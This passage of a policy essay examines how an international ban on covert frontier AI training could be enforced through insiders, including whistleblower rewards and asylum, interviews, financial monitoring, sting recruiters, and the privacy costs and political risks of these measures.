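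Several of these could begin quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources (such as whistleblowers and interviews) and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. But that rating means only that there is no major technical obstacle. It assumes strong political will, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their ratings.

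### Paying and protecting people who talk

Scher would give insiders a secure and anonymous way to report a secret project, a large reward, and asylum for themselves and their families. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has similar provisions. It would protect suppliers, contractors and anyone else with useful information, presumably including an engineer who had turned down a job. It would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting.

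The usual model for rewards is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and Scher puts the total paid since 2010 at more than $2 billion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest cases, in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of its customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three shared $83 million, or 20 per cent of that.

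On average, each of them received nearly $28 million. A covert project might have to pay an engineer $4.4 million a year, so a reward of that size would exceed six years' pay and could tempt even a well-paid insider. But a foreign government that broke a treaty would be unlikely to pay a fine, so a reward set at 30 per cent of the fine would probably be worth nothing. The reward would have to be a fixed sum, paid by the countries that wanted the information. The treaty draft leaves such payments optional because they might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

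Money may also matter less to whistleblowers than the SEC's totals suggest. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of well-known cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 87 per cent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27 per cent of cases, though rewards were rarely available. The paper also cites a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who were entitled to 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered, but still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe their motives this way, and Beri and Baker tried to allow for that by comparing several accounts of each case they studied.

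If moral motives matter this much, the number of tips would depend heavily on whether engineers agreed with the ban. Engineers who thought frontier training might kill millions of people would have a strong reason to report it, but those who thought the ban was foolish, or that their country needed the model to defend itself, might stay silent however large the reward.

Protection probably matters at least as much as money. Employers retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample (a range because some facts are unknown), and four received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged more than 40 per cent of them from speaking. They all spoke anyway, so fear has presumably silenced many others.

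Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and contains only famous, successful tips, so it cannot show how often people who know a secret report it. It does suggest three difficulties for an AI authority. The first is that the sample has few precedents for tips from outsiders, such as a rejected candidate or a puzzled former colleague. At least 27 of the 30 tipsters were insiders, and only two were certainly outsiders.

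Half the whistleblowers began by telling someone inside their organisation. In a covert project, an internal report would warn the managers before an inspector heard about it. More than 80 per cent had gone to an outside body by their last attempt, so an authority would want engineers to know about its reporting channel before they needed it. Beri and Baker recommend compulsory training and an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

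The third difficulty is that whistleblowers may report too late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, which is quick for a fraud but could be too late for a training run that lasts a few months. An engineer who joined during the preparations would have longer to act.

AI agents could replace some human engineers, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers to protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring developers to train AI engineering agents to refuse illegal work and report it. A covert project could remove this training, but whoever did so would become another possible whistleblower.

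### Reaching people whom a government is watching

An anonymous website is of little use to an engineer whose government has filled her office with cameras and tampered with her computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors secure a building near her workplace and that her employer send staff there regularly. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long she stayed.

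The visits need not take much of interviewers' time. As an invented example, if each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies made four half-hour visits a year, the interviews would total 10,000 hours, or the work of six or seven full-time interviewers. Suppliers would be harder to cover. Some employ about 100,000 people, so inspectors would have to choose the most relevant. An employer might also send impostors instead of its real engineers. Inspectors could check visitors against published papers and social media, and ask technical questions that an impostor would struggle to answer. The impostors could also report the deception.

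An engineer could use her visit to check what her employer had told the inspectors about her work. This would help with one of the hardest cases, in which managers falsely tell their staff that a regulator has approved a training run. She might see that the company had declared a much smaller run, or none at all. In the earlier example of a run with 100 staff, the chance of a leak within two years would rise from about 10 to 87 per cent if all 100 learned the truth instead of only five.

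Baker and colleagues would limit what employees could disclose. An engineer could answer agreed questions about possible violations but could not hand over the model or its code. Without such limits, a company or state might reasonably suspect the inspectors of stealing its technology.

The visits would work only at organisations that inspectors already knew about, since a secret laboratory like the one in Shenzhen would send nobody. Its engineers would have to contact a foreign government on their own, and asylum would matter much more to them. The treaty draft gives two American precedents. A 1949 law let the Central Intelligence Agency bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Nuclear inspections, by contrast, offer informants no explicit protection from their own governments.

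Even asylum may not tempt engineers whom a state has chosen for their loyalty, and it is hard to claim if the state has taken their passports or kept their children in the country.

### Interviews and lie detectors

Interviews can expose a project even if nobody wants to betray it, because people who are lying may contradict one another. Under the treaty draft, the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working in related fields. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but the researcher may be afraid to tell the truth with one of its officials in the room.

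Weapons inspectors faced this problem in Iraq. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave them the right to interview Iraqi scientists without government observers, and to take them abroad with their families. On 7 March 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on its terms, seven of them in the previous week. An American-led coalition invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

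Investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion, though the refusals had looked like evidence of them. A scientist with nothing to hide could still have refused because he feared what his government would do if it did not know what he had said. An AI authority should therefore be careful about treating a refusal as a sign of guilt, especially in a country where talking to foreigners is dangerous.

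Scher disagrees with Baker and colleagues about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scher would fund the research, although scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues agree that a reliable lie detector would make interviews much more effective, but they do not recommend developing one because governments could easily abuse it.

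Screening everyone would also produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of 5,000 engineers work for a covert project, and a test catches 90 per cent of liars but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people (these numbers are invented). It would flag nine of the ten, along with 499 innocent engineers. Looking more closely at all 508 might be feasible, but nobody should lose a job or a passport because of such a test.

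### Following money and jobs

Banks already send governments reports of suspicious payments, and Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one such report exposed an international bribery scheme. Investigators made several arrests and seized more than $100 million. Wasil and colleagues would ask banks to look for large purchases of AI hardware, and Scher would also use financial intelligence to detect hiring.

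Chips leave a larger financial trace than engineers do. At the treaty draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $310 million. Ten engineers at $4.4 million each would cost $44 million a year, and the payments may look like ordinary technology salaries. But salaries have the advantage of leading investigators to named people. If an authority already had a list of people who had run very large training jobs, it could ask banks about unexplained income among a few thousand people instead of millions. A careful project could still pay its engineers through shell companies, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge.

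The treaty draft would also let inspectors monitor where researchers work. It doesn't specify how, but the simplest method would be to require people on the list to report each change of employer. This would greatly reduce the problem of engineers going silent for innocent reasons. If they had to report within 30 days, an analyst could check an engineer's new employer within weeks, instead of waiting 18 months to rule out garden leave.

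The rule would miss anyone who kept their old job while advising a covert project. Scher suggests borrowing the methods companies use to detect second jobs, such as checking network activity and badge records. Linwei Ding's case is discouraging, because Google had such records and still needed an outsider's tip to catch him.

An authority could also pay experienced people to stay away from covert work. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs and in contact with foreign colleagues, which would make them less likely to help other countries build weapons. The treaty draft cites the center as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment and for using incentives alongside penalties. The center's success is hard to measure because nobody knows how many scientists would have sold their skills without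 it.

A similar scheme for AI would be affordable. Paying 2,000 people $500,000 a year each would cost $1 billion a year, less than a tenth of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. But it would not raise a covert project's costs by much. Suppose a ban had cut an engineer's lawful pay to $500,000 and the scheme doubled it to $1 million. If she had a 10 per cent chance of being caught and faced a penalty as bad for her as losing $20 million, the pay she would need from a covert project would rise only from $2.8 million to $3.3 million. The scheme would be more useful for keeping in touch with her. She would have a reason to tell the authority where she worked, and she would already know an official to contact if somebody made her a strange offer.

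### False recruiters

Scher proposes sting operations in which investigators would pose as a covert project to see who was willing to join it or rent it chips. Police already use this method against drug dealers, terrorists and people trying to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction.

Stings could do more good by deterring engineers from accepting real offers than by catching those who accept fake ones. As an invented example, suppose a covert project approaches 50 engineers and investigators approach another 50 with equally convincing offers. An engineer who accepts one of these offers has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, even if the real project carries no risk. If she could earn $2 million a year lawfully and getting caught would cost her $20 million, she would need $24 million a year to accept, compared with $4.4 million if her chance of being caught were 10 per cent.

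Stings would also give an engineer a reason to report an offer, since she might fear it was a test. If stings lowered the acceptance rate from one in five to one in ten and raised the share of refusers who report from 2 to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report over the course of ten hires would rise from 55 to 99 per cent.

The method has serious drawbacks. Investigators would have to separate reports of their own offers from reports of real ones. They might also tempt someone into a crime she would not otherwise have considered, which in some countries would give her a defence in court. Engineers would be afraid to answer lawful start-ups that recruit quietly. A government that tried this on another country's engineers would look as if it were recruiting spies.

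A project that recruits only old friends would avoid most of these effects, since an engineer is unlikely to suspect that a colleague of ten years is an undercover officer. But it would have fewer people to choose from, and investigators might persuade one of the friends to cooperate.

### What criminal penalties might achieve

Scher speculates that a criminal ban would leave only 1 to 10 per cent of frontier research, but he says this depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the ban. His estimate covers total research effort, which would fall partly because investors would withdraw their money, so it does not show how many engineers would break the law.

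As a rough guide, 1 to 10 per cent of 5,000 technical staff is 50 to 500 people. That would be more than enough for a project that needed three to ten experienced engineers to copy an older model, if it could find them. A project trying to go beyond the frontier would probably need dozens, so at the low end of Scher's range it would have to recruit most of the people in the world who were still willing, and approach many who were not.

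Severe penalties could also silence people who had taken part. Beri and Baker found that 20 to 33 per cent of their whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing they reported. If everyone who had worked on a covert run faced prison, an engineer who regretted joining would be safer saying nothing. The treaty draft addresses this by including criminal prosecution in the retaliation it would forbid against people who report in good faith. A project's managers would then have to worry that any of their staff could escape punishment by reporting first.

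### Privacy, nationality and lawful secrecy

These measures would give governments a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. European privacy law already limits how far ASML can track its former engineers, and a public register of AI engineers' jobs, pay and interviews would be far more intrusive. It would also give foreign spies and covert recruiters a list of the people they want.

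Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The treaty draft accepts this risk but argues that without such measures a handful of people might control a superintelligence, which would be worse. It suggests limiting the authorities' powers to a narrow purpose, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to come soon and to concentrate power. Others can still accept Scher's narrower point that whistleblower channels intrude very little and carry little risk of misuse, which is a good reason to set them up before a register.

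Investigators might also begin to suspect people because of their nationality. The Shenzhen project particularly wanted Chinese-born engineers, so investigators might be tempted to watch all of them. The US Justice Department started a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, the China Initiative, in 2018 and ended it in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent.

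Suspecting engineers because they were born in China is unfair and would probably also reduce the number of tips. Chinese-born engineers are among the people most likely to hear about an offer from a secret Chinese project, or to recognise a former colleague who has joined one, but they are less likely to tell an authority that treats them as suspects. Investigators would do better to choose whom to investigate by their experience with very large training jobs and by what they have done.

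Monitoring could also drive researchers abroad. An engineer who dislikes regular interviews might move to a country outside the agreement, where inspectors could not question her and a covert project could hire her more easily. The treaty draft would limit this by allowing research on uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and by keeping AI chips away from countries that don't join. Neither measure would stop her from giving advice over the internet.

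Lawful stealth start-ups would lose some of their secrecy, but only the authority would need to know what they were doing. A start-up could register its owners, engineers and chips confidentially, and investigators could check the details without publishing them. Scher expects organisations with the skills for forbidden research to declare themselves, and registration would extend this to small companies that hire people with those skills.

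Registration could make hiring traces much more informative. In the invented example of 1,000 quiet start-ups, ten covert companies and 196 innocent ones showed a cluster of departures. If 90 per cent of the innocent companies registered and passed the check, only about 20 innocent companies would remain suspects, and the chance that a suspect was covert would rise from about 5 per cent to about a third. If half the covert companies also registered and fooled the inspectors, the chance would still be about 20 per cent.

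### When a state protects its own project

Most of these measures need a government's help. A state running a covert project could leave its engineers off the register, approve their unusual salaries and tell them what to say in interviews. Other countries would then have to rely on defectors and on their own intelligence agencies, which can work without that state's permission.

If they learned of a suspect site, they could ask for a challenge inspection. Under the treaty draft, a country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Nobody could remove 10,000 chips unnoticed in that time, though the staff could stop a training run and delete its records. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

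But an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve every inspection unanimously. Under the current draft, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

The treaty draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run its own verification effort with access to all the information inspectors collect. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would at least know, and could weigh the refusal together with the missing engineers, the strange job offers and whatever its spies had found. It could then respond with sanctions or, as a last resort under the draft, with sabotage or military force. Before doing anything so dangerous, its leaders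 would need much better evidence than a pattern of unusual hiring.
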